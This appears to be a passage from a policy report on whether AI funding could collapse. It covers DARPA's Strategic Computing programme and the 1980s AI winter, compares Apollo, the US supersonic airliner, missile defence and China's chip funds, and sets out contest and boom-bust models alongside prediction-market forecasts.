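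Strategic Computing therefore did not cancel all new spending on AI in 1988, although it is often said to have done so. The programme's total budget peaked that year at $132 million. Schwartz raised the budget for speech recognition and started new work on machine learning and on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI. Even his reduced budget for AI and robotics was about twice the $14 million a year that DARPA had spent on AI before Strategic Computing, although the categories do not match exactly.

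DARPA gradually shifted the programme's goal from machine intelligence to high-performance computing, meaning very fast machines for problems such as weather prediction. Its managers never formally told Congress what had happened to the original goal, and Congress did not ask. Officials kept the budget line but changed what it paid for, then let the programme end in June 1993. Hardly anyone noticed, so the government abandoned the race with little embarrassment.

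The Fifth Generation project had ended almost as quietly a year earlier. Its researchers had built parallel computers and software for reasoning in logic, but the machines could not converse, translate or interpret pictures as planned. Roland and Shiman credit the project with contributing significantly to Japan's computing infrastructure, but conclude that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. Because the ministry had planned a ten-year project, it could let the funding run out on schedule without canceling it.

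### How deep the fall was

The best yearly figures for federal spending on AI come from a 1992 study that the National Research Council reproduces. They cover the boom but stop just before the largest cuts.

| Year | DARPA basic research ($ million) | Civilian agencies' basic research ($ million) | All federal AI, without Strategic Computing ($ million) | All federal AI, with Strategic Computing ($ million) |
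|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 56.6 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 16.5 | 94.1 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 41.0 | 23.5 | 136.0 | 252.0 |
| 1987 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 165.0 | 257.0 |
| 1988 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 159.0 | 274.0 |

The totals with Strategic Computing probably overstate spending on AI, because they seem to include the programme's work on chips and parallel computers. The $116 million it added in 1986 matches the figure Roland and Shiman give for its entire allocation that year. The totals without it leave out some AI research, so the true figure lies between the two. On either measure, federal funding for AI more than doubled in four years.

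In 1988 DARPA cut its funding for basic AI research by $8 million, but civilian agencies raised theirs by $8.5 million, and total federal support for basic AI research hardly changed. Because AI had several public funders, it was less exposed to one sceptical official than machine translation had been in 1966.

Evidence for the 1990s is patchier. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which covered basic AI research and some related subjects, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But in 1995 the agency was also spending about $60 million on an applied programme in intelligent systems and software. The National Research Council reports that federal funding for all computer science research reached almost $1 billion that year. Government support for computing was thus strong while AI was out of favour.

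*21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) describes how early successes with expert systems made attendance at AI conferences rise sharply by the mid-1980s, before the boom ended. Attendance at the main American conference, run by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reportedly fell 74%, from 5,334 people in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. The conference had come to attract companies looking for products and investments as well as researchers presenting papers, so its attendance is a better guide to commercial interest than to research funding, which probably fell by much less.

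Whether the period meets this report's test for a winter depends mainly on private spending, for which there is no good data series. DARPA's cut was just under half in real terms, and DARPA was only one funder. The Lisp-machine market lost far more than half its value, but many of its customers kept using AI programs on cheaper computers. The test's other condition, that funders cite disappointment as a reason, is easier to establish because Schwartz said plainly that AI's methods were not good enough. The late 1980s and early 1990s are the best candidate for a true AI winter, and Roland and Shiman use the term, but nobody has shown that total funding halved.

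### Hendler's explanation

The computer scientist James Hendler offered an explanation of this winter in 2008 that has little to do with the rivalry between states. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises the three conditions that Hendler thought had combined to cause it:

- The American government had cut funding for AI research in the 1970s, and the effect arrived five to ten years late because approved projects ran their course.
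- AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to subjects where they had made less progress.
- Hardware for running AI became much cheaper and easier to own.

The evidence that cheaper hardware mattered is strong, since it put the Lisp-machine companies out of business. It is also plausible that researchers disowned expert systems. The National Research Council found that most of AI's commercial successes were hidden inside larger software systems, where few people would credit them to AI.

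Hendler's claim that the 1970s cuts had a delayed effect is harder to accept as stated. According to the National Research Council, support for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much" in that decade, though DARPA demanded more tangible results. Kahn also believed that the lean years had left universities with more talented researchers than they could pay, which should have made a recovery easier. Hendler's argument is stronger if the damage came from the kind of research DARPA funded. A decade of pressure for quick applications could have left the field short of new methods, and Schwartz complained of that shortage.

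If Hendler is right, a determined government could have addressed only part of the problem, by paying for more long-term research in the 1970s. It could not have made companies buy Lisp machines once a cheaper computer did the same job, without subsidising an obsolete product.

### What rivalry did

Rivalry with Japan was one of several causes of the American Strategic Computing programme. Roland and Shiman trace the programme to four circumstances: researchers' belief that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress; Reagan's military build-up; Japan's Fifth Generation project; and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They decline to guess whether it would have happened without any one of these. Between Kahn's first draft in September 1982 and his second in May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the stated reason for the programme, but much of the research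 agenda stayed the same. This suggests that DARPA's managers had already decided what to build and were looking for the rival most likely to persuade whoever approved the money.

The commercial boom was also under way before the government programmes began. XCON was working by 1980, and companies were forming to sell expert systems before Strategic Computing had spent anything. The case that rivalry mattered is stronger for Britain, because its government had shown little interest in large-scale AI funding between the Lighthill report and the Japanese announcement.

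There is less evidence that rivalry sustained funding. By 1989 the Cold War was ending, and Japan seemed to many Americans a greater threat than the Soviet Union. If competition protected AI, it should have done so then. Instead, DARPA cut AI funding and spent more on high-performance computing, which its managers thought was a better way to stay ahead. In its 1992 budget, the White House requested $638 million for high-performance computing across several agencies, an increase of $149 million. American officials still wanted to lead in computing but changed their minds about how to do it, much as their predecessors still wanted Russian science translated after losing faith in machine translation.

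Even that increase was hard to obtain, because some of President George H. W. Bush's advisers opposed any policy that favoured particular industries. Michael Boskin, who chaired his Council of Economic Advisers, was quoted as asking, "potato chips, semiconductor chips, what is the difference?" Despite fear of a foreign rival, officials still disagreed about whether the government should support an industry at all.

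Rivalry probably inflated the promises indirectly. The Fifth Generation made Congress willing to consider a very large programme, and Cooper believed he could get the money only by promising specific machines. People then judged AI by those promises. Roland and Shiman point out that advocates of nuclear power and the space shuttle exaggerated in the same way, so the size of the budget may matter more than the presence of a rival. But in this case the rival helped make such a budget possible.

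Some of the people who told policymakers about the foreign threat stood to profit from the response. Feigenbaum was developing the ideas for *The Fifth Generation*, a book about the Japanese challenge, while turning his work on expert systems into a business. He was a founder of Teknowledge and a director and shareholder of the company that became IntelliCorp, and both firms won Strategic Computing contracts. He had real expertise, and these interests do not show that he was insincere.

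State support did not rescue the companies either. IntelliCorp and Teknowledge shrank back to their earlier niches. Thinking Machines, which built a well-known parallel computer with DARPA's help, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, a year after critics in Congress accused DARPA of favouring it. Some observers thought DARPA's support had harmed the company by shielding it from the market for too long.

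### What survived

Strategic Computing produced a good deal of working technology. The table gives the main outcomes as Roland and Shiman describe them.

| Area | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition and language understanding | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983; some applications reached the military and the market |
| Battle management | The Navy received two useful expert systems for planning and analysis |
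| Logistics planning | DART, a program for planning the loading of military transport, served in the 1991 Gulf War |
| Parallel computing | Practical machines, though hard to program for most purposes |
| General-purpose expert systems | Not achieved |
| Computer vision | No reliable general method |
| Pilot's assistant | Some useful components, then cancelled |
| Autonomous land vehicle | Cancelled, but related research continued at Carnegie Mellon |

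The naval system, FRESH, was a narrow success. It tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific and helped officers decide which to assign to a task. By 1987 it did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours. DART's contribution to the Gulf War is said to have been worth more than everything DARPA spent on AI during Strategic Computing, but this is difficult to check because it depends on what the Army would have done without DART.

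Speech recognition is the clearest case of state funding sustaining a branch of AI through the winter. DARPA stopped funding it in 1976 and resumed in 1984. This time its managers and the researchers agreed in advance how to test the systems, and a government standards body helped run yearly evaluations. Groups from several countries took part and quickly copied whatever worked best. In 1986 DARPA gave the first of several contracts to Dragon Systems, a small company founded by two former Carnegie Mellon students. Dragon released a program that could take continuous dictation in 1997, and IBM soon followed. Part of the technique came from statistics and engineering, and many of the people who developed it did not think of themselves as AI researchers.

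By late 1988, DARPA estimated that the programme had also helped to pay for 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates in computer science. *Computer technology*, a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that it would be "misleading to label the undertaking a failure", even though its changes of direction caused waste.

These results count against the view that the money was wasted, but they are compatible with a collapse, because funding and confidence in AI can both fall while engineers continue to improve particular tools. They also suggest that statistics about "AI" exaggerate the damage. Speech recognition, planning software and parallel computing kept their funders partly because people could support them without believing in intelligent machines.

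## What happened to funding in other state-backed technology races

AI has had at most two winters, a small sample, but governments have also used foreign rivals to justify other expensive technologies. This section compares four programmes that each tried to develop something new over at least eight years, and whose supporters pointed to a rival abroad. Two of them, the Apollo moon programme and the American supersonic airliner, lost their funding while the rivalry continued. The other two, American missile defence and China's state semiconductor funds, kept theirs despite disappointing results. Missile defence is less comparable because it is purely military, while the others are civil or dual-use, but it is included because much of the case for lasting AI funding depends on military demand.

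Choosing two cases of each kind makes it easier to see how the kinds differ, but it also means the cases can't be used to estimate how often rivalry protects a budget.

### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing Americans on the Moon, although polls showed that most of the public opposed the spending. NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.8% in fiscal year 1961 to a peak of 4.4% in 1966. The yearly figures below come from The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset*, which adjusts for inflation with NASA's index of aerospace costs.

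| Fiscal year | Share of federal spending (%) | NASA budget ($ billion, 2025 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 4.41 | 64.9 |
| 1967 | 3.45 | 59.4 |
| 1968 | 2.65 | 52.0 |
| 1969 | 2.31 | 42.9 |
| 1970 | 1.92 | 37.6 |
| 1971 | 1.61 | 31.3 |
| 1972 | 1.48 | 29.6 |
| 1973 | 1.35 | 28.8 |
| 1974 | 1.21 | 24.0 |
| 1975 | 0.98 | 23.0 |

Slightly more than half of the real decline in space funding between 1966 and 1975 had come by the end of fiscal 1969, three weeks before the United States won the race with the first Moon landing. Some of that early decline was probably the normal result of finishing the rockets and launch sites. The rest was a political choice. Logsdon (2014) points out in *Lessons from the Past* that President Johnson refused to approve any of NASA's plans for what should follow Apollo, so no new project replaced the spending. Rivalry with the Soviet Union protected the landing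 but not space spending in general, even before the race was over.

According to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, the Defense Department's space budget grew from $1.7 billion in 1966 to $2.0 billion in 1969, while NASA's budget shrank from $5.2 billion to $4.0 billion. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

In February 1969 Thomas Paine, NASA's acting head, again appealed to the rivalry, writing to the newly elected President Nixon that America's position in space relative to the Soviet Union was "at stake". In *After the Moon, Mars?*, Logsdon (2015) calls this "rather tone deaf", because Nixon had made clear that he wanted to cooperate with Moscow. Although the Cold War continued, the president no longer wanted to compete in space.

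Nixon gave domestic reasons for spending less. He told Paine in January 1970 that the polls, and the people he talked to, favoured cuts in space. He also worried about appearing to take money from social programmes. His *Statement About the Future of the United States Space Program* (Nixon, 1970), issued that March, treated reaching the Moon as a goal the country had achieved and said that space would now have to compete with other national priorities. Clay Thomas Whitehead, one of his aides, later remarked that neither NASA nor anyone else had ever given the White House a compelling reason to push space. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, records that Apollo's budget fell by nearly half in one year and that NASA cancelled the programme's last three planned missions during 1970.

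NASA's real budget stayed below half its 1966 level from 1971 to 1989. The fall easily meets the strict test's requirements for the size and length of a winter, but not its other condition, because Apollo had done what its supporters promised. NASA also kept a substantial programme. Nixon approved the space shuttle in January 1972, partly because it let astronauts keep flying without committing the country to another expensive destination, and the agency's budget held steady at about a third of its peak from 1975 to 1986.

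### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 Pan American took options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing. Kennedy announced an American competitor within days. Bugos (1976) writes in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* that the progress of Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 set the pace of the American programme throughout. American officials felt they could slow down a little in 1965, when Britain cancelled a military aircraft whose development would have helped Concorde.

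Kennedy had listed three reasons the government might stop: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public would not tolerate. By 1969 all three applied, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history written in the 1970s. Boeing had won the contract with a wing that swung back in flight, but abandoned the swing wing because its machinery was too heavy. The aircraft's design weight had grown from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds. The expected price per aircraft rose from $10–15 million in 1963 to $60–80 million by 1971. In a test, the government had exposed Oklahoma City residents to eight sonic booms a day for five months, and more than a quarter of those polled said they could not learn to live with them.

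Two official reviews in 1969 were unfavourable to the project. One panel concluded that the foreign threat was not materialising, because Concorde would be noisy and costly to run. Nixon went ahead anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport. Bugos thinks the approaching demonstration of Concorde, which first flew supersonically that October, strongly influenced him. If so, Concorde's progress kept the American project going for about eighteen more months.

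US government funding for a supersonic transport (SST) rose unevenly and then stopped. Congress approved $11 million for fiscal 1962, $20 million for 1963 and $60 million for 1964. The government asked for no new money in 1968, and Congress provided $85 million for fiscal 1970. In May 1970 the House approved $290 million for the following year by only 176 votes to 172, and in December the Senate refused it. A compromise kept the work going until March 1971, when the House voted 217 to 204 to delete $134 million, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971), and the Senate declined by 51 to 46 to restore it. The House reversed its decision in May by 201 to 195, but a week later the Senate ended the programme by 58 to 37, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The government had spent about $1 billion.

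Such narrow margins make any simple explanation doubtful. If three senators had changed sides in March, the Senate would have restored the money. Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental case alone would have been enough to end the funding. The case history puts more weight on priorities: in a weak economy with a tight budget, a subsidy worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year had become hard to defend.

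Supporters of the American supersonic transport appealed to international rivalry. After the Senate voted against funding it in March, Nixon (1971), in *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, called the vote a severe blow to American leadership in aerospace. But the foreign aircraft did not look like commercial successes. A congressional subcommittee revisited the subject in 1973 and found that Concorde threatened neither American jobs nor American pre-eminence. Bugos believed that a second American attempt would have had more support if Concorde had been obviously profitable.

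### Missile defence

President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to protect the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles. His administration requested $5.2 billion for the Defense Department's share of the research in fiscal 1988, and about $37 billion over five years (Congressional Budget Office, 1987). The United States never built the shield Reagan proposed, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

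The programme outlasted both its original purpose and its original rival. Spending rose again in the early 2000s, after President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences and ordered a much smaller system against possible attacks from Iran, Iraq or North Korea. The budget fell by more than $1 billion in 2006, after a period of heavy investment in deployment. In 2007 it reached $9.4 billion, according to *MDA and the Color of Money*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deepest one-year cut came in 2010, and by fiscal 2017 the request was down to $7.5 billion, partly because of legal caps on federal spending. Funding then recovered, and Congress authorised $10 billion for fiscal 2019, according to CSIS's *FY 2021 Missile Defense and Defeat Budget Tracker*.

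These sums are not adjusted for inflation, and a request is not the same as spending. Still, Reagan's plan for 1988 to 1992 averaged $7.4 billion a year, so the request for 2017 was worth much less than he had wanted three decades earlier. Funding lasted but repeatedly fell short of what its planners wanted. It also continued after the main rival disappeared, so it gives only limited support to the idea that rivalry sustains technology. The program's supporters replaced an ambitious goal with an easier one and found other countries to defend against.

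### China's semiconductor funds

China set up its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014 with the stated aim of self-sufficiency in chips. China's rivalry with the United States became more prominent as Washington restricted Chinese access to chip technology. Each round of fundraising has been larger than the last.

| Round | Money raised (billion yuan) | Approximate value ($ billion) |
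|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 | 19.5 |
| 2019 | 204.1 | 28.7 |
| 2024 | 344.0 | 47.5 |

The figures, from Fortune (2024), are for capital raised, so they do not show how much the fund spent each year between rounds. But they are strong evidence that the government's commitment grew after the 2022 scandal. That summer, China's anti-corruption agency said it was investigating at least six current or former executives of the fund or its management company, including the fund's president, according to Caixin Global's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022). The South China Morning Post compared the affair with the 2006 Hanxin case, in which what was supposedly China's first home-grown chip turned out to be a fake.

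Beijing targeted the people running the fund but kept the policy. Fortune says the likely motives for the larger third round were high-profile successes at Chinese chipmakers and the widening American effort to hold the industry back. Because the fund's supporters could point to working factories and better chips alongside the failures, its survival is weaker evidence about what happens when a technology disappoints across the board. American restrictions also made it harder for China to abandon domestic chips and buy foreign ones, otherwise the obvious way to save money.

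### What separates the cases

| Programme | Funding | Goal | Main customer | How the rival appeared | Who depended on the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Down 65% in real terms, 1966–1975 | Reached in 1969 | Civilian space agency | Beaten | Over 400,000 workers at the peak |
| Supersonic airliner | Ended in 1971 | Not reached | Airlines | Flying, but unlikely to make money | Mainly Boeing and Washington State |
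| Missile defence | $9.4 billion in 2007; $10 billion authorised for 2019 | Open-ended | Armed forces | Collapsed; smaller states took its place | Unclear |
| Chinese chips | Larger in each round | Open-ended | Chip industry | Ahead, and restricting supplies | State banks and local governments among the investors |

Apollo ended partly because it had a definite goal. Once astronauts had landed on the Moon, Nixon saw little political benefit in sending more. Missile defense and chip development have no comparable end point, because rivals keep improving their own missiles and chips. But Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner even though that project had not reached its goal either.

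The contrast between NASA's budget and the Defense Department's space budget suggests that military demand protects funding. But it doesn't guarantee it, because Strategic Computing also had a military customer and DARPA still cut its AI research. China's funds show that an industry can keep receiving public money even when the armed forces aren't its main customer.

A rival's success seems to matter most when the technology has to pay for itself. Concorde frightened American officials while it was a plan with airline orders, but worried them much less once they doubted that anyone could fly it profitably. Airlines were also already ordering an attractive alternative, the Boeing 747, which was slower but much cheaper to run. Machine translation, an earlier case, also had a cheaper substitute, but China had no comparable alternative to advanced chips.

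Local interests appear to delay funding cuts more than they prevent them. Apollo employed people across the country, and its budget fell anyway. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of the period, says the nation was never going to hold NASA and military programmes at their 1967 levels just to keep aerospace workers employed. The airliner's chief supporters in the Senate, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson of Washington State, won easily for years because they controlled committees that other senators needed, but this stopped working when the aircraft became a national election issue. The Transportation Department had sent each member of Congress a map of the subcontract money their state could expect. The economist George Eads answered with a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back. In China, local-government investment firms put their own capital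 into the third Big Fund, which gives them a reason to want the policy to continue but also exposes them to its losses.

AI resembles the two survivors in that leadership has no agreed finish line, armed forces are buying the technology, and each side can see the other making progress. These similarities are reasons to expect governments to keep some AI programme going through a slump, but weaker reasons to expect that programme to be large or to fund the same kind of AI. Missile defence lasted by becoming more modest, and the sums involved were small by AI's standards. Even at Apollo's peak share of federal spending, the American government, which now spends roughly $7 trillion a year, would provide about $310 billion, less than half of the $700 billion projected for AI infrastructure at the largest American technology companies in 2026.

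Private companies did not provide most of the money in any of these four programmes, which is their biggest difference from AI. The airliner came closest to testing private commitment, and the result was not very encouraging. Manufacturers resisted paying a quarter of the development cost until the government cut their share to a tenth. Airlines put in $58.5 million of risk capital, but asked for it back when Congress cancelled the project, and got it. An attempt in 1971 to continue on purely commercial terms attracted too little interest from airlines, manufacturers or banks. In a severe AI slump, the state would have to take over from private investors, which neither the American nor the Chinese government had to do in these programmes.

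## What models of rivalry and of boom and bust predict

Apollo and the American supersonic airliner lost their funding while the United States still had a rival, because politicians no longer thought winning was worth the money. A simple economic model of rivalry predicts such cuts. It also gives a rough idea of how much spending would fall if governments lost some of their faith in AI.

### A contest for a prize

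In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, two sides compete for a prize by spending money that neither can recover. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth V, and one side spends x while the other spends y, the first side's expected gain is:

V·x/(x + y) − x

A side should keep spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. For the first side, this happens when V·y/(x + y)² = 1. Identical rivals spend equal amounts, so the condition reduces to x = V/4. Each spends a quarter of the prize's value, and together they spend half.

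V is the difference in value to a country between winning and losing, which may be much less than the total value of AI. If a country would gain $1,000 billion from AI as the leader and $600 billion as a follower, its prize is $400 billion. A country has less reason to compete for first place if it expects to buy the technology cheaply from the winner, a kind of trade that Dari-Mattiacci (2013) considers.

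The two sides may also value the prize differently, a case that *The theory of contests*, a survey of this literature, treats separately. If side A values the prize at V₁ and side B at V₂, A spends V₁²·V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and B spends V₂²·V₁/(V₁ + V₂)². The figures below are invented and can be read as billions of dollars.

| Prize as A values it | Prize as B values it | A spends | B spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
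| 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 400 | 200 | 89 | 44 | 133 |
| 400 | 133 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| 400 | 40 | 33 | 3 | 36 |

When both sides halve their estimate of the prize, total spending halves, although they are competing as directly as before. When only B halves its estimate, B cuts its spending by more than half and has a one-in-three chance of winning. A's estimate is unchanged, but A also cuts its spending because a weaker opponent takes less spending to beat. Total spending halves once B's estimate has fallen to a third of A's. One committed government therefore can't be relied on to maintain total spending.

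Rivalry still raises spending a great deal in this model. A state with no rival could secure the prize for almost nothing, whereas a state with an equal rival spends a quarter of the prize's value. But that spending depends on how much the state believes the prize is worth, so it falls if the belief weakens, even when the rival remains. This fits the end of the 1980s, when American officials still worried about Japan but DARPA had less confidence in AI's methods.

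A rival's surge in spending does not always provoke a matching one either. If the prize is worth V and the rival spends y, a state's best response is to spend √(V·y) − y. With a prize of 400, the state should spend 100 if its rival spends 100. If the rival raises its spending to 225, the state should cut its own to 75, because catching up has become too expensive.

Cheaper technology would not necessarily end a spending race. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a more general contest in which each player also has its own cost per unit of effort. If the price of computing halves for both sides, each buys twice as much and spends the same amount. If the price halves for only one side, the contest becomes lopsided and both spend a little less, 89 instead of 100 in the example above.

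The model leaves out the benefits a country would get from AI even without beating its rivals, such as higher productivity. Including them would raise the predicted spending, but they depend even more directly on whether the technology works.

### Spending as insurance

The best reply to this argument is that a state may fear defeat so much that it keeps paying for a technology it doubts. The prize is worth V = p × S, where p is the probability that AI will give a decisive advantage to whoever leads, and S is what a state would lose by coming second. If p is 40% and S is 1,000, the prize is worth 400 and each side spends 100. If p is only 1% but S is 40,000, the prize is still worth 400 and each side still spends 100.

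That is $40 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year. A government that thinks AI could decide a major war might well put the stakes that high. Officials could then reasonably fund AI even while expecting it to disappoint, just as homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen. Homeowners also pay more for insurance than they lose on average, and a cautious government might likewise spend more on AI than the average loss it is guarding against.

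However, high stakes explain high spending better than they explain stable spending. Halving p halves V, whatever S is. A government that lowered its estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage from 2% to 1% would still cut its spending by half.

Insurance prevents a cut mainly when something other than the estimated value of the prize was limiting the budget. Suppose each side values the prize at 4,000 and would like to spend far more than 100, but legislators or shortages of chips and electricity hold it to 100. Both sides' estimates of the prize can then fall by 90% before either wants to spend less than 100. Spending could also hold up if officials' estimate of the stakes rose as their hopes for the technology fell, or if they could see their own programme failing but not their rival's.

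Even where the insurance argument holds, it may justify only a fairly small programme. A government that mainly wants to avoid being caught unprepared could fund just enough research to follow the leaders' work and catch up if necessary.

Private investment can also affect how much a government spends. Suppose a government values the prize at 400, faces an equal rival and cares only about its country's total spending. It wants that total to be 100. If companies spend 60, it adds 40, and if companies cut back to 10, it adds 90. This is the best theoretical case for expecting states to step in when investors leave. But if the bad news that made companies cut back also halves both governments' estimate of the prize, the target falls to 50. The government then adds 40 to the companies' 10, the same amount as before, and the country's total spending halves.

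A government also has no reason to add money while companies are spending more than its target. Its budget would start to rise only after private spending had fallen below the target, which could require a large drop.

### How a boom can overshoot

The contest model takes belief as given and does not represent change over time. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, February 2026) models how a technology market can swing between boom and bust without an outside shock, but it does not include rival states.

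The full model follows four quantities for each technology. They use x for supply, y for demand, z for investment and u for market capacity, the level that demand would reach if nothing satisfied it. Four equations give the rate at which each quantity changes over time:

- **Supply:** dx/dt = b·z − d·x. Investment creates supply, and existing supply wears out.
- **Demand:** dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/u) − α·x·y. Demand grows towards the market's capacity and falls as supply satisfies it, much as predators reduce the number of their prey.
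- **Investment:** dz/dt = α·x·y − c·z. Brisk sales attract investment, which otherwise fades away.
- **Capacity:** du/dt = σ × (neighbours' demand − own demand), or zero when that is negative. Capacity can therefore grow but never shrink.

The neighbours in the last equation are related technologies. The main simulations have ten technologies in a network, each linked to about five others. Innovation spreads along these links because growth in one technology enlarges the market for its neighbours, as the transistor did for the rest of the computing industry. The diffusion rate, σ, sets how fast innovation spreads.

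Whether the market stabilizes depends mainly on σ and on α, which governs how strongly sales draw in new investment. Roman and Bertolotti first analyzed a single technology with a fixed capacity of 100. If α is below 0.001, the product never takes off. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, supply, demand and investment reach steady levels. Above about 0.005, all three rise and fall in regular cycles indefinitely.

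Instability starts sooner in the network. When α and σ are both 0.001, the market overshoots once and then settles. If σ is raised to 0.005, the market goes through irregular booms and busts until demand collapses to zero. These swings are chaotic in the mathematical sense. Two simulations whose starting demand differed by 0.01 soon diverged, so even someone who knew the equations could not predict the date of a crash far in advance.

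Growing market capacity can hide this danger. In the single-technology case, the value of α at which cycles begin is inversely proportional to capacity. An α of 0.001 is much too low to cause cycles when capacity is 100, but roughly enough when capacity reaches 500. A market can become unstable just by growing, even if investors behave as they did before. In the chaotic regime, capacity keeps rising through every crash, so the opportunity always looks larger than before. Demand recovers quickly and sets off another rush of investment, and each boom and bust is generally bigger than the last.

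### Public money in the boom and in the slump

Roman and Bertolotti conclude that another AI winter "is not inevitable but remains structurally plausible". They want policymakers to moderate the pace of investment, spread knowledge more widely and fund foundational research during downturns, but think economic and geopolitical competition is pushing policy the opposite way. If they are right, rivalry makes a winter more likely by feeding the boom.

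Their model does not test the proposal for counter-cyclical funding (public money that rises when private money falls), because none of the equations includes public money. Public money is fairly easy to add, though, and if it rises with the boom, it can help cause the bust. If a government tops up private investment by half, it pays in most when sales are strongest, which has the same effect as raising α in the investment equation by half. With a capacity of 100, a market with an α of 0.004 is steady, but the subsidy raises the effective α to 0.006, and the market begins to cycle.

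Suppose the government instead pays in a fixed amount, g, in every period. Investment can then no longer fade to nothing, because it stays at or above g/c, which is 20 times g at the value of c that Roman and Bertolotti use. Payments that grew during a slump would raise this floor when it was most needed. It would take a simulation to find out whether they would also prevent the cycles, and Roman and Bertolotti did not run one.

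In an ordinary contest, governments that spend in proportion to their belief in the prize will spend most when everyone is enthusiastic and cut back when everyone is disappointed, as the American government did with AI in the 1980s. Insurance spending, by contrast, is meant to continue through periods of doubt. A state AI strategy could contain both kinds of spending, so its total budget in a good year is a poor guide to what it would do in a bad one.

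The boom-and-bust model is weak evidence about AI. Roman and Bertolotti chose its parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and did not fit them to AI investment. They compare the chaotic regime mainly with 6.1 million sales of NFTs, a type of digital collectible, between 2017 and 2021. The graphs look alike, but predator-prey equations produce cycles easily, so the resemblance is not very surprising. The model also assumes that supply uses up demand, which may be wrong for AI because companies may want more of it as it improves.

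Roman and Bertolotti also recommend faster diffusion because it lets technologies grow for longer in a simpler version of their model without investment, but in the full model it can make the market chaotic. They partly resolve this tension by arguing that markets centred on a few highly connected technologies become unstable sooner, and that open standards could spread the connections more evenly. For the same reason, they warn that government purchasing that favours a few winners could make a crash more likely.

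### What forecasters expect

Neither model gives a probability for an AI winter, and none of the current forecasts described below matches the strict test for one. The closest is Grunewald's personal estimate, made in 2023, of a 5% chance that annual AI investment would halve by 2030. A question by Anthony (2018) on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, covered only the period to the end of 2021.

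The most heavily traded of the current questions is Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, on which people bet real money. It resolves to "yes" if at least three of the following happen within 90 days:

- Nvidia's share price closes 50% below its record.
- A fund of semiconductor shares closes 40% below its record.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip stays at or below $1.00 for five days (the question does not state the unit of time).
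- The shares of any one of five named hardware suppliers close 50% below their record.

None of these is a measure of total funding. *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*, a question on Manifold, a forecasting site where people trade with play money, comes closer. The answer is yes only if at least three major news outlets describe a sustained downturn as an AI crash or something similar. The downturn can be a documented reduction in venture funding for AI or a 30% fall in the shares of three leading companies. Another Manifold question, *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?*, depends entirely on a fund that holds the seven largest American technology shares.

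The only question that mentions an AI winter is Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* It covers government policies, agreements among developers and sabotage, and requires that AI capabilities appear to stop growing for at least 12 months. The strict test excludes this kind of pause.

FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026) is about actual spending. The table gives these forecasts with their dates.

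| Source | Event | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Three of the six events by 31 December 2026 | Summer 2026 | 12% |
| Manifold | AI bubble pops before 2028 | Spring 2026 | 39% |
| Manifold | Share fund falls 35% within ten trading days, by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 20% |
| Manifold | The same, by the end of 2027 | Spring 2026 | 41% |
| Manifold | Humans deliberately cause an AI winter | 2025 | 24% |
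| FutureSearch | Significant pullback in AI capital expenditure by 31 December 2026 | August 2026 | 13% |

By 10 October the Polymarket figure had fallen to 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). It probably fell partly because less time was left for the bubble to burst.

FutureSearch thought a real decline was less likely than its 13% suggests. Much of the 13% came from the chance that a strict reading of the rules would count several cancelled data centres as a pullback, even though local opposition and power shortages had caused most of the cancellations. Capital expenditure at the top spenders had risen from $131.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $171.2 billion in the second.

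Individuals disagree far more than the markets do. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between Remmelt and Marcus on a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt gave himself about a one-in-four chance of winning, while Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%. The LessWrong post *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* gives a 70% chance of "a large reduction in investment in AI" and a market crash by August 2029, an estimate that had already been revised more than once.

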